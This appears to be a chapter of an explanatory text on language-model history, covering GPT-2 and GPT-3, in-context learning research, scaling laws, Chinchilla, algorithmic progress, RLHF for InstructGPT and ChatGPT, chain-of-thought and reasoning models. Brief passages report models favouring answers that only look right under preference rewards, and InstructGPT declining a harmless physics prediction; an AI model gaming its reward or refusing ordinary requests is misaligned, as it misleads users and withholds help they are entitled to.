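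When OpenAI released the full model in November, it published what it and its partners had learned. People rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the half-size model's 6.72, so releasing the larger model added little risk from more believable text. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use might need to reach 99.9% or more.

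OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This was weak evidence that the full model was safe, because OpenAI had not yet released it and could not observe most uses of the smaller ones. The nine-month delay allowed time for useful studies, but it did not keep the technology from anyone with $50,000 and enough time.

### GPT-3

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, to test whether in-context learning would improve with size. The largest is usually called GPT-3. It has 96 layers, each with 96 attention heads, and represents each token as a vector of 12,288 numbers. Its prompt could hold 2,048 tokens. The design is largely GPT-2's, but in every other layer a token attends mainly to its neighbours, which saves computation.

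All eight models trained on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of these came from Common Crawl, this time filtered for similarity to better-quality text, and the rest came from a larger version of WebText, books and Wikipedia. The loss kept falling smoothly as training compute grew, in line with the scaling laws OpenAI had published a few months earlier.

The scores below are percentages, except for CoQA and DROP (F1) and translation (BLEU). The last column gives the best earlier result, nearly always from a fine-tuned system.

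| Test | No examples | One example | Several examples | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word (LAMBADA) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| Questions about a document (CoQA) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| Reading that needs counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 |
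| French to English | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| English to French | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 | 45.6 |

GPT-2 scored 55 on CoQA and 4.1 on Natural Questions. GPT-3's lead over earlier systems in French-to-English translation is doubtful, since Brown and colleagues suspected that they had missed better ones. Examples can help on LAMBADA because, without them, nothing in the prompt indicates that the missing word must end the sentence, and a model often predicts a word that could come in the middle. A few passages with a blank at the end make the format clear.

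Few-shot scores generally rose faster with size than zero-shot scores. Adding the LAMBADA examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points and raised the largest model's by 10. The model with 13 billion parameters solved about half of two-digit additions and subtractions, while GPT-3 solved all the additions and 98.9% of the subtractions. GPT-3 also solved 80% of three-digit additions, about a quarter of those with four digits and a tenth of those with five. It had probably not memorised the answers, because the researchers found only 17 of the test's 2,000 three-digit additions in the training data, and many of its mistakes came from failing to carry a 1.

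On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task. The larger BERT, fine-tuned on 125,000 examples, averaged 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0. So by 2020 a user with a few dozen examples could get roughly the results that had required a labelled dataset and a training run in 2018, but fine-tuning still gave much better results to anyone who had enough data.

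GPT-3 failed at some tasks. When asked to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than chance. It was also weak at deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On ANLI, a set of such questions chosen to be hard for language models, all the smaller models scored at chance even with examples, and GPT-3 did only somewhat better. Brown and colleagues suspected that comparing two sentences is difficult for a model that reads only from left to right, and thought a BERT-like model of the same size might do better. GPT-3 also got less than 1% correct when reversing the letters of a word, even after 100 examples. Its input is split into tokens, typically longer than a single letter, so it doesn't receive the spelling directly.

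There were also doubts about the test data, because GPT-3 was trained on so much of the web. The researchers had tried to remove test questions from the training text, but a bug left some in and retraining would have cost too much. Instead, they rescored the model on questions with no detectable overlap with the training text. Most scores hardly changed, but the researchers marked the results of two tests as suspect.

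GPT-3 revived the worry behind GPT-2's staged release. About 80 Americans per model tried to distinguish short news articles written by the model from ones written by people. They were right 86% of the time for a deliberately bad model and 52% of the time for GPT-3, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Recognising a task or learning it

In-context learning could work in two ways. The examples may only indicate which skill from pretraining the model should use, or the model may work out a new rule from them. Brown and colleagues left the question open and expected the answer to vary by task. The ability to translate must come from pretraining, since ten sentences are too few to learn French from. But GPT-3 could also remove random symbols from inside a word, turning "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" into "succession". It managed this 8% of the time without examples, 45% with one and 67% with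 100. This task is unlikely to occur on the web, which suggests that the model learned it from the prompt.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found strong evidence for recognition. They gave models 16 examples and replaced the correct labels with random ones, so a positive film review might be labeled "negative". If models learned the rule from the examples, their scores should have collapsed. Over 26 datasets and six models, including GPT-3, each used in two ways, scores mostly fell by no more than 5 points. Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered several models' scores by 3 to 16 points, and using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly. The examples apparently helped by showing the format, the kind of text and the possible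 answers.

Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed every label in the prompt, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive". They still scored the answers against the true labels. A model that ignored the examples would keep its usual score, and one that followed them perfectly would score zero. The score of text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, far below chance, so it must have picked up the reversed rule from the prompt. Large models also did well when the labels were "foo" and "bar", which have no meaning to recognise.

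The two experiments can be reconciled. Reversed labels contain a rule to learn, but random labels don't, so with random labels a model does best to rely on what it learned in training. The sets of models also differed. The original GPT-3, the largest model in the first study, dropped only to chance with reversed labels in the second, so it stopped relying on its prior knowledge but did not adopt the new rule. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that reversing the labels usually lowered accuracy significantly across the models it tested, which rules out the view that labels hardly matter.

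Researchers have since looked for both processes inside the model. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, examined attention heads in models of 3 to 34 billion parameters. Before a Transformer predicts a token, it compares its final vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. The stored vectors for the labels "positive" and "negative" span a plane. Some heads recognise the task by moving the final vector towards that plane, which favours the two labels over all other words. Others apply the rule in the examples by turning the vector within the plane towards the correct label. When the researchers switched heads off, they found that the two effects were largely separable. They mainly tested classification with eight examples, so the division may be less clean in longer and more open tasks.

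A model's behaviour also depends on how varied its training was. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) studied a simple statistical method, kernel regression, on small problems in which every task is a hidden linear formula. The method was trained on 16 tasks. As the number of training samples grew, it first learned the average task, then approximated a general procedure that worked on new formulas, and finally memorised the 16. Memorising was the best strategy for the training objective because every training prompt came from one of those tasks. Web text contains far more than 16 tasks, which may be why language models keep some general ability, though a result about linear formulas can't establish that.

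*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) takes a middle position. A model cannot recognise a task that never occurred in pretraining, but it may be able to build one from parts that did. This seems the most useful idea for understanding agents, whose assignments are often new combinations of familiar steps. So both recognition and learning occur, and the balance depends on the model, the task and the prompt. There is still no general theory, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, calls in-context learning "poorly understood".

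Learning a label from 16 examples is also much easier than learning a body of knowledge from a long document. *CL-bench* (2026) has 1,899 tasks that depend on new material in the prompt. GPT-5.1, the best model tested, solved 23.7% of them. The marking is strict, with an average of about 17 criteria per task, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger than GPT-5.1. Still, the result shows that five years after GPT-3, models were far from fully able to learn from a prompt.

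### One model behind an interface

At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes. A separate fine-tuned copy for every customer would have been very expensive to store and run. With prompting, the parameters stay the same, so a single copy can translate for one customer and classify emails for another. OpenAI kept the model on its own computers and sold access to it. As Tech Policy Press describes, users logged in, typed a prompt and paid between a tenth of a cent and 7 cents for about a thousand words, depending on the version. Selling access also let OpenAI control who used the model. It had delayed GPT-2 by nine months, and it did not publish GPT-3's parameters at all.

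Developers no longer needed a dataset to build the first version of a product. They could write a prompt in an afternoon, try it and change a sentence if it failed. But the model had to process the instructions and examples again with every request, and small changes in wording could alter the results. Fine-tuning therefore remained worthwhile for narrow tasks that a company performed millions of times.

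The practice has continued beyond GPT-3's short prompts. *From Context to Skills* (2026) describes "skills", short text files of instructions that software places before a model's prompt to prepare it for a particular kind of work. GPT-3 was awkward to instruct because it had learned to continue text, not to carry out requests. It might respond to a question with an answer or with a list of further questions. OpenAI had to train its models to carry out requests before it could offer ChatGPT to the public.

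## What larger training runs and better methods each contributed

GPT-3 outperformed GPT-2 mainly because it had a much larger training run. Over longer periods the causes are harder to separate, because developers spent more on each run at the same time as chips performed more operations per dollar and better methods got more out of each operation. Training compute is spending multiplied by operations per dollar. Multiplying that by the gain from better methods gives effective compute, which lets researchers compare models from different years. If a developer spends ten times as much on chips that perform twice as many operations per dollar, training compute rises 20-fold. If the developer also uses a method that needs a third of the operations for the same result, effective compute rises 60-fold.

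### The first scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how a Transformer's loss depends on its size, its training data and its training compute. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The results followed power laws, in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always lowers the loss by the same percentage. For models with ample data the law was

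L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. Doubling N lowers the loss by 5%. When the researchers chose the best model size for each budget, ten times as much compute lowered the loss by 11%. At that rate, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The shape of the model hardly mattered. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 altered the loss by only a few percent.

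The same paper contains a rule for estimating training compute. To process one token, a Transformer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or four. For N parameters and D tokens, training compute is therefore

C ≈ 6ND

The rule ignores the comparisons between tokens in attention, which are a small part of the work unless the text is very long.

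A fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers mostly followed this advice. Gopher, a 2021 model from Google's DeepMind laboratory, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3.

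### Chinchilla's correction

DeepMind soon found that this advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and described the loss with a formula in parameters and data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text with certainty. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little training text. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Gopher, the formula gives

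1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99

Gopher's size cost it very little, and its shortage of text cost it five times as much. A model with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens needs about the same compute, and its predicted loss is

1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.94

Hoffmann and colleagues called this second model Chinchilla and trained its 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, the test of academic and professional knowledge, against Gopher's 60.0% and GPT-3's 43.9%. It also took less compute to run. The comparison with Gopher was imperfect because Chinchilla also used a newer rule for adjusting its parameters and a slightly different vocabulary, and these were the only two comparable runs at that scale.

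The researchers estimated the best allocation in three ways, and all three showed that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a model should have roughly three times as many parameters and train on roughly three times as many tokens. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the narrow margins of error that the original paper gives for its fitted formula, but the finding of equal growth did not depend on that formula alone.

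Part of the earlier error came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, and much of the final improvement comes as it gets small. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run and took the losses partway through as the results of shorter runs. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were higher than they would have been in runs planned to end there. Most of their models were also very small.

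A common version of the Chinchilla rule is 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of using the model afterwards. A company that expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained for longer than the rule recommends. Meta's LLaMA3 8B was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

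### Training compute from BERT to GPT-6 Astra

Applying C ≈ 6ND to the early models gives these figures:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, larger version (2018) | 340 million | 128 billion, with repeats | 2.6 × 10²⁰ |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | About 9 billion per pass | 8 × 10¹⁹ per pass |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
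| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ |

The figure for BERT is an upper estimate, because Google used shorter passages for most of the training. The 9 billion tokens for GPT-2 come from a public reconstruction of its dataset. OpenAI did not publish how many times the model went through that text, but the news publication Transformer equates 10²⁷ operations with a million GPT-2 training runs. That puts one run at about 10²¹ operations, or 12 passes through the text.

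Companies now rarely publish the numbers needed to apply the rule. The research institute Epoch AI estimates training compute from chips and training time where it can, and otherwise from benchmark scores. Its *Models over 1e25 FLOP* (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) found that estimates from scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models with known compute. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times figures of 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations for GPT-1 and nearly 10²⁷ for GPT-6 Astra.

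| Model | Training compute (operations) | Quality of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low precision, from chips and training time |
| Grok 3 (xAI, February 2025) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High precision |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Approximate |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | At most 10²⁶ | Stated by Anthropic |
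| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Nearly 10²⁷ | New York Times figure |

GPT-6 Astra took roughly four million times as much compute to train as BERT. Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Anthropic's statement covers most of its 2026 models but doesn't rule out larger ones. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* guesses that Claude Mythos 5 took 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations to train.

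More compute does not always mean a better model. Some of the Claude models within Anthropic's limit of 10²⁶ FLOP were among the most capable available at release, although Grok 3 had used more than four times that amount about a year earlier. GPT-5 also used less training compute than GPT-4.5. But these figures count only the final training run. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

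### Estimating progress in methods

Researchers can measure the gain from a better method by how much less compute it needs to reach the same loss. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated this gain from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. All had known sizes, amounts of training text and losses on standard collections of text. The researchers took Chinchilla's formula and replaced N and D with effective values that grow over time:

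N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)), D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. The rates g and h describe how quickly better methods increase the effective value of a given number of parameters or tokens. If models of the same size, trained on the same amount of data, keep getting better, the fit attributes the improvement to these rates.

Better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given loss about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. An extrapolation from 2014 to 2023 suggests that they had the same effect as multiplying compute by as much as 22,000. Training compute itself grew about a millionfold over the same period, so effective compute grew by a factor of as much as 22 billion. By this estimate, training compute contributed a little under 60% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, and better methods contributed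 the rest.

Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of the millionfold increase. If operations per dollar doubled every two years, in line with Moore's law, they rose about 23-fold in nine years. Larger budgets, spent on more chips and longer runs, would then account for the remaining factor of 44,000.

The 22,000-fold gain is much less certain. Ho and colleagues never directly observed a gain of that size, because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with the compute of 2023. They also could not separate better algorithms from better training text. Their model treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled, so if the developers with the best methods also have the most compute, the fit can attribute gains from methods to compute, or the reverse. Anson Ho later called this objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI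 progress*, and accepted that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

### Gains that grow with scale

The calculation also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small modern Transformers and removed one improvement at a time, such as a newer way of encoding word positions, to measure how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together with the change from an LSTM, the leading recurrent network before the Transformer, they reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, so some of the improvements overlapped.

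The advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the run. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a lower one, it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended the two trends to the budgets of 2023 and arrived at a total gain of 3,360-fold:

- 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule
- 3.7-fold from Chinchilla's balance of parameters and tokens
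- 2.6-fold from all the other improvements they counted

By this account, two ideas produced 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. With very little compute, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade. The large gains are extrapolated from small experiments. The biggest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs stopped at about a hundred-thousandth of the compute to which the estimate applies.

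If the result holds, the yearly rate of progress depends on what researchers compare with. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that adding a mixture of experts to a Transformer, so that each token passes through only part of the network, halves the compute needed at any scale. A company that trains ever larger models of this kind will measure an efficiency gain over the LSTM that grows by 63% a year, even if it develops no new methods. Its gain over an ordinary Transformer will stay at twofold, so by that measure its rate of progress is zero. Much of the progress credited to new inventions may therefore have come from a few old ones whose benefit grew as budgets rose. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts this criticism of the usual formula and considers an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms stop helping once a developer lacks the compute to exploit them.

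Better training text is the other large source of gains. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. The best combinations at 10¹⁹ operations showed a 12-fold gain from newer text and a 3.7-fold gain from newer designs. Together they gave only about a 15-fold gain, based on the measured rate of 1.57-fold a year. Early collections resembled GPT-2's WebText, while newer ones start from the whole web and use a trained classifier to select the text that improves a model most.

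These proportions may not apply to the largest models. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one can benefit from more text even if the average quality is lower. Many design changes save little computation but keep long runs on thousands of chips from failing, so an experiment with small models misses most of the value of these changes. The score also came from fairly easy multiple-choice tests, where suitable training text may help more than it would with programming.

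Estimates of the overall rate therefore vary widely. Some studies count only pretraining, while others include gains from post-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds that similar yearly figures can measure different things, such as savings in training a model or savings in running it. Ho's best guess for all training methods is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. That range is too wide to tell whether methods or compute contributed more in recent years. It is more certain that the two depended on each other, since the most valuable methods made larger runs worthwhile.

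### Training GPT-2 again for $73

The cost of matching GPT-2 fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. According to Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, training the original in 2019 took 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU chips, which cost about $43,000 at $8 per chip-hour. In January 2026, Karpathy reported beating GPT-2's average score on 22 tests after 3.04 hours of training on eight Nvidia H100 chips, for about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

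Others soon reduced the training time further. In March 2026, a different training dataset helped cut it to 2.02 hours. *NanoChat Training Summary and Status* (2026), an AI-generated log from June, lists a record of 1.65 hours. At the same hourly price, that run would cost about $40, less than a thousandth of the original cost.

The 600-fold fall in cost has several causes. The price of a chip-hour dropped from $8 to about $3, and the number of chip-hours dropped from 5,376 to 24, partly because an H100 does far more in an hour than a 2019 TPU. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy's account of the project, also credits faster software for attention, a better rule for adjusting the parameters, and better training text. Because hardware contributed to the fall, the figure can't be used to measure progress in methods. Even with cheaper hardware included, the rate of 2.5-fold a year is slower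 than the one Ho and colleagues found for methods alone, which fits the evidence that better methods bring smaller gains in small training runs.

A related contest comes closer to isolating the effect of better methods, because contestants use the same type of machine throughout. They try to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The research organisation METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain. But the contestants could test an idea in minutes and tune everything to one known target. METR warns that training such a small model probably differs greatly from training one with more than 100 billion parameters.

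People who repeat an old result also know that it is possible and can start from methods that others discovered. Some can train a new model to imitate the original. DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance and took only about 3% of the compute to train, but this saving was possible only because Google had already trained BERT. Developers building the most capable models of the day have no stronger model to imitate, and an idea that works in a small test may fail in a large run. Reproducing GPT-2 cheaply therefore makes an old capability available to more people, but it doesn't show that the next capability will cost little to develop.

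### Sudden abilities and smooth losses

The scaling laws predict loss, but people want to know what a model will be able to do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, as appeared to be the case with GPT-3's arithmetic. They argued that such abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models, so further scaling might produce more unexpected abilities.

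Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens and that a test gives credit only if all ten are right. If each token is right with the same probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰. Imagine a series of ever larger models:

| Chance that a token is right | Loss per token | Chance that the whole answer is right |
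|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90.4% |

The loss falls steadily, but the test score stays near zero for the first three models and then rises sharply. On a 100-question test, the first two models would probably get at most one answer right, so the improvement between them would be invisible. Giving partial credit for each correct token would reveal it.

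*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo plotted results with continuous measures, most of the apparent jumps in ability became smooth curves, though they allowed that some might be real. The paper also reports sudden changes inside small models during training. The scoring method therefore explains many apparent jumps, but probably not all.

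The objection also does not solve the practical problem of predicting all-or-nothing scores. These scores are often the ones that matter, because a sum with nine of its ten digits correct is useless to someone who needs the right answer. To predict them from partial credit, a forecaster would have to know in advance which task to measure, how many steps it has and how quickly accuracy at each step will rise. An early mistake in a calculation also tends to make later steps wrong, so errors are not independent.

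Loss is easier to predict because it averages over an enormous number of tokens of every kind. For the same reason, it contains little information about any one ability. Suppose the answers to sums make up one token in 100,000. If a model learns to add, and its probability of the correct answer rises from 10% to 90%, its average loss falls by only 0.00002, which is too little to see on a chart of the loss.

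Gopher and Chinchilla are a real example. On a collection of Wikipedia text, Chinchilla's perplexity was 7.16 and Gopher's was 7.75, a difference in loss of about 0.08. Chinchilla averaged 7.6 points higher on MMLU, doing better in 51 of the 57 subjects, the same in two and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. The formula correctly predicted which model would have the lower loss, but it could not have identified the four subjects in which Chinchilla did worse.

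## Following instructions and reasoning before answering

A lower pretraining loss does not by itself make a model do what a user asks. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments. This continuation was a reasonable prediction, since writing exercises on the web often appear in lists. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options without picking one, though it answered the question in about half of its attempts. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment research, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model was guessing at a pattern, as if the request were text on a random web page.

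Post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, changes this behaviour. OpenAI first used it to make models carry out requests and later to make them work through a problem before answering.

### Training on human preferences

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps. First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers or from the contractors themselves.

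Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and they did this for 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. The researchers used the pairs to train a reward model, a language model with 6 billion parameters whose last layer produces a single number, the reward, in place of token probabilities. The loss for each pair is

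−log σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the difference between two rewards into a probability that a person prefers the first answer. If the better answer gets a reward of 2 and the worse one a reward of 1, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the rewards are swapped, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The resulting rewards are a rough guide to quality, because contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors who weren't in the training data about 70% of the time.

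The last step was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. InstructGPT answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training adjusted the parameters to increase

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer and r is the reward. The probability of the answer is π(y | x) under the current model and π₀(y | x) under the model fine-tuned on demonstrations. The term with β penalizes drift from that earlier model. If training has made an answer 100 times as likely as before, the logarithm of that ratio is 4.6, so with β = 0.1 the answer loses 0.46 points of reward. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards odd texts that the reward model scores too highly. In the last term, z is ordinary pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues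 added this term because reinforcement learning alone had lowered scores on older tests such as SQuAD and French-to-English translation, and it reversed much of that decline.

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The largest InstructGPT model, the same size as GPT-3, won 85% of comparisons with it, and 71% when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. The contractors were judging requests typical of OpenAI's customers, so these results don't show that the small model had as much knowledge as GPT-3. On tasks that required using only information in the prompt, InstructGPT models made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also made new kinds of mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the false premise and gave several possible reasons. It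 didn't predict what a cannonball would do to a pumpkin when asked, probably because the researchers had told the contractors to reward humility.

For the largest model, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together used less than 2% as much compute as pretraining. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) therefore describes the process as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts.

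### ChatGPT

OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT by applying the same method to conversations. People wrote both sides of a dialogue, the user's and the assistant's, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these dialogues with InstructGPT's training data, which it had converted to dialogues. Trainers then ranked alternative replies from their conversations with the chatbot, and OpenAI ran several rounds of reinforcement learning.

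The model underlying ChatGPT belonged to the GPT-3.5 series and had finished training in early 2022, months before ChatGPT launched in November. InstructGPT models had been the default for OpenAI's paying developers since January. The main change for the public was access. Anyone could open a web page, type a request in ordinary words, and follow up with a question or a correction. OpenAI offered the service free as a research preview to learn about its strengths and weaknesses.

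In the launch announcement, OpenAI also said that ChatGPT sometimes gave wrong answers that sounded plausible, and that reinforcement learning had "no source of truth" to correct them. The chatbot was wordy because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. A reward based on human preferences can favour answers that only look right, which becomes a serious problem when the question is too hard for the person judging the answer.

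### Chain-of-thought prompting

Large models could already solve harder problems if the prompt led them to write out the steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models a few solved examples, as in GPT-3's few-shot prompts, but put a short explanation before each answer. One test question was how many apples a cafeteria had after starting with 23, using 20 and buying 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples had no explanations, but when they did, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the right answer.

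Eight examples of this kind more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT model and Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Only models with around 100 billion parameters or more benefited. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical explanations and did worse than when the examples gave only answers.

A Transformer does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so a model that must answer immediately can do little calculation first. Writing extra tokens before the answer allows more calculation and also stores intermediate results that the model can attend to later. To test which of these mattered, Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots before the answer, which added calculation but stored no intermediate results in the text. The dots did not help, and neither did an explanation written after the answer. The benefit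 apparently depended on writing useful steps before the answer.

### o1 and compute spent while answering

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the first failed. OpenAI published few details of the training and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

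OpenAI tested o1 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high school students. Its previous model, GPT-4o, solved 12% of the problems. With one attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74%. It solved 83% when it made 64 attempts and gave the most common answer, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts.

These scores reflect two separate uses of compute. Training uses compute once to change the model's parameters, while answering uses more compute for every question and leaves the parameters unchanged. At two operations per parameter for each token, Chinchilla, with its 70 billion parameters, needs about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations to write a 100-token answer. Adding 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 100 times as many. Chinchilla would have to write about 420 million of these longer answers to use as much compute as its training did. Reinforcement learning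 also involves writing answers, but the compute it uses counts as training compute because the results change the model.

OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on the AIME rose steadily with the logarithm of either kind of compute, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the compute. Extra attempts are most useful when there is a way to pick out the good ones. The 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, allowed competitors 50 submissions per problem. Under that limit, a version of o1 trained further on programming scored 213 points when software selected its submissions, and would have averaged 156 with random ones. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal, and didn't need selection software because the contest's own tests identified the correct programs.

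### DeepSeek-R1 and answers a program can check

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made public a method for training such models. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from the pretrained version of its V3 model, using reinforcement learning without any worked solutions from people. Simple programs assigned the rewards instead of a reward model. For a mathematics problem, a program compared the final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, it ran the model's code on a set of tests. The model also received a reward for placing its reasoning between the required markers, but the content of the reasoning did not affect the score.

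For each question, the model wrote 16 answers with rewards r₁ to r₁₆. Training then used each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

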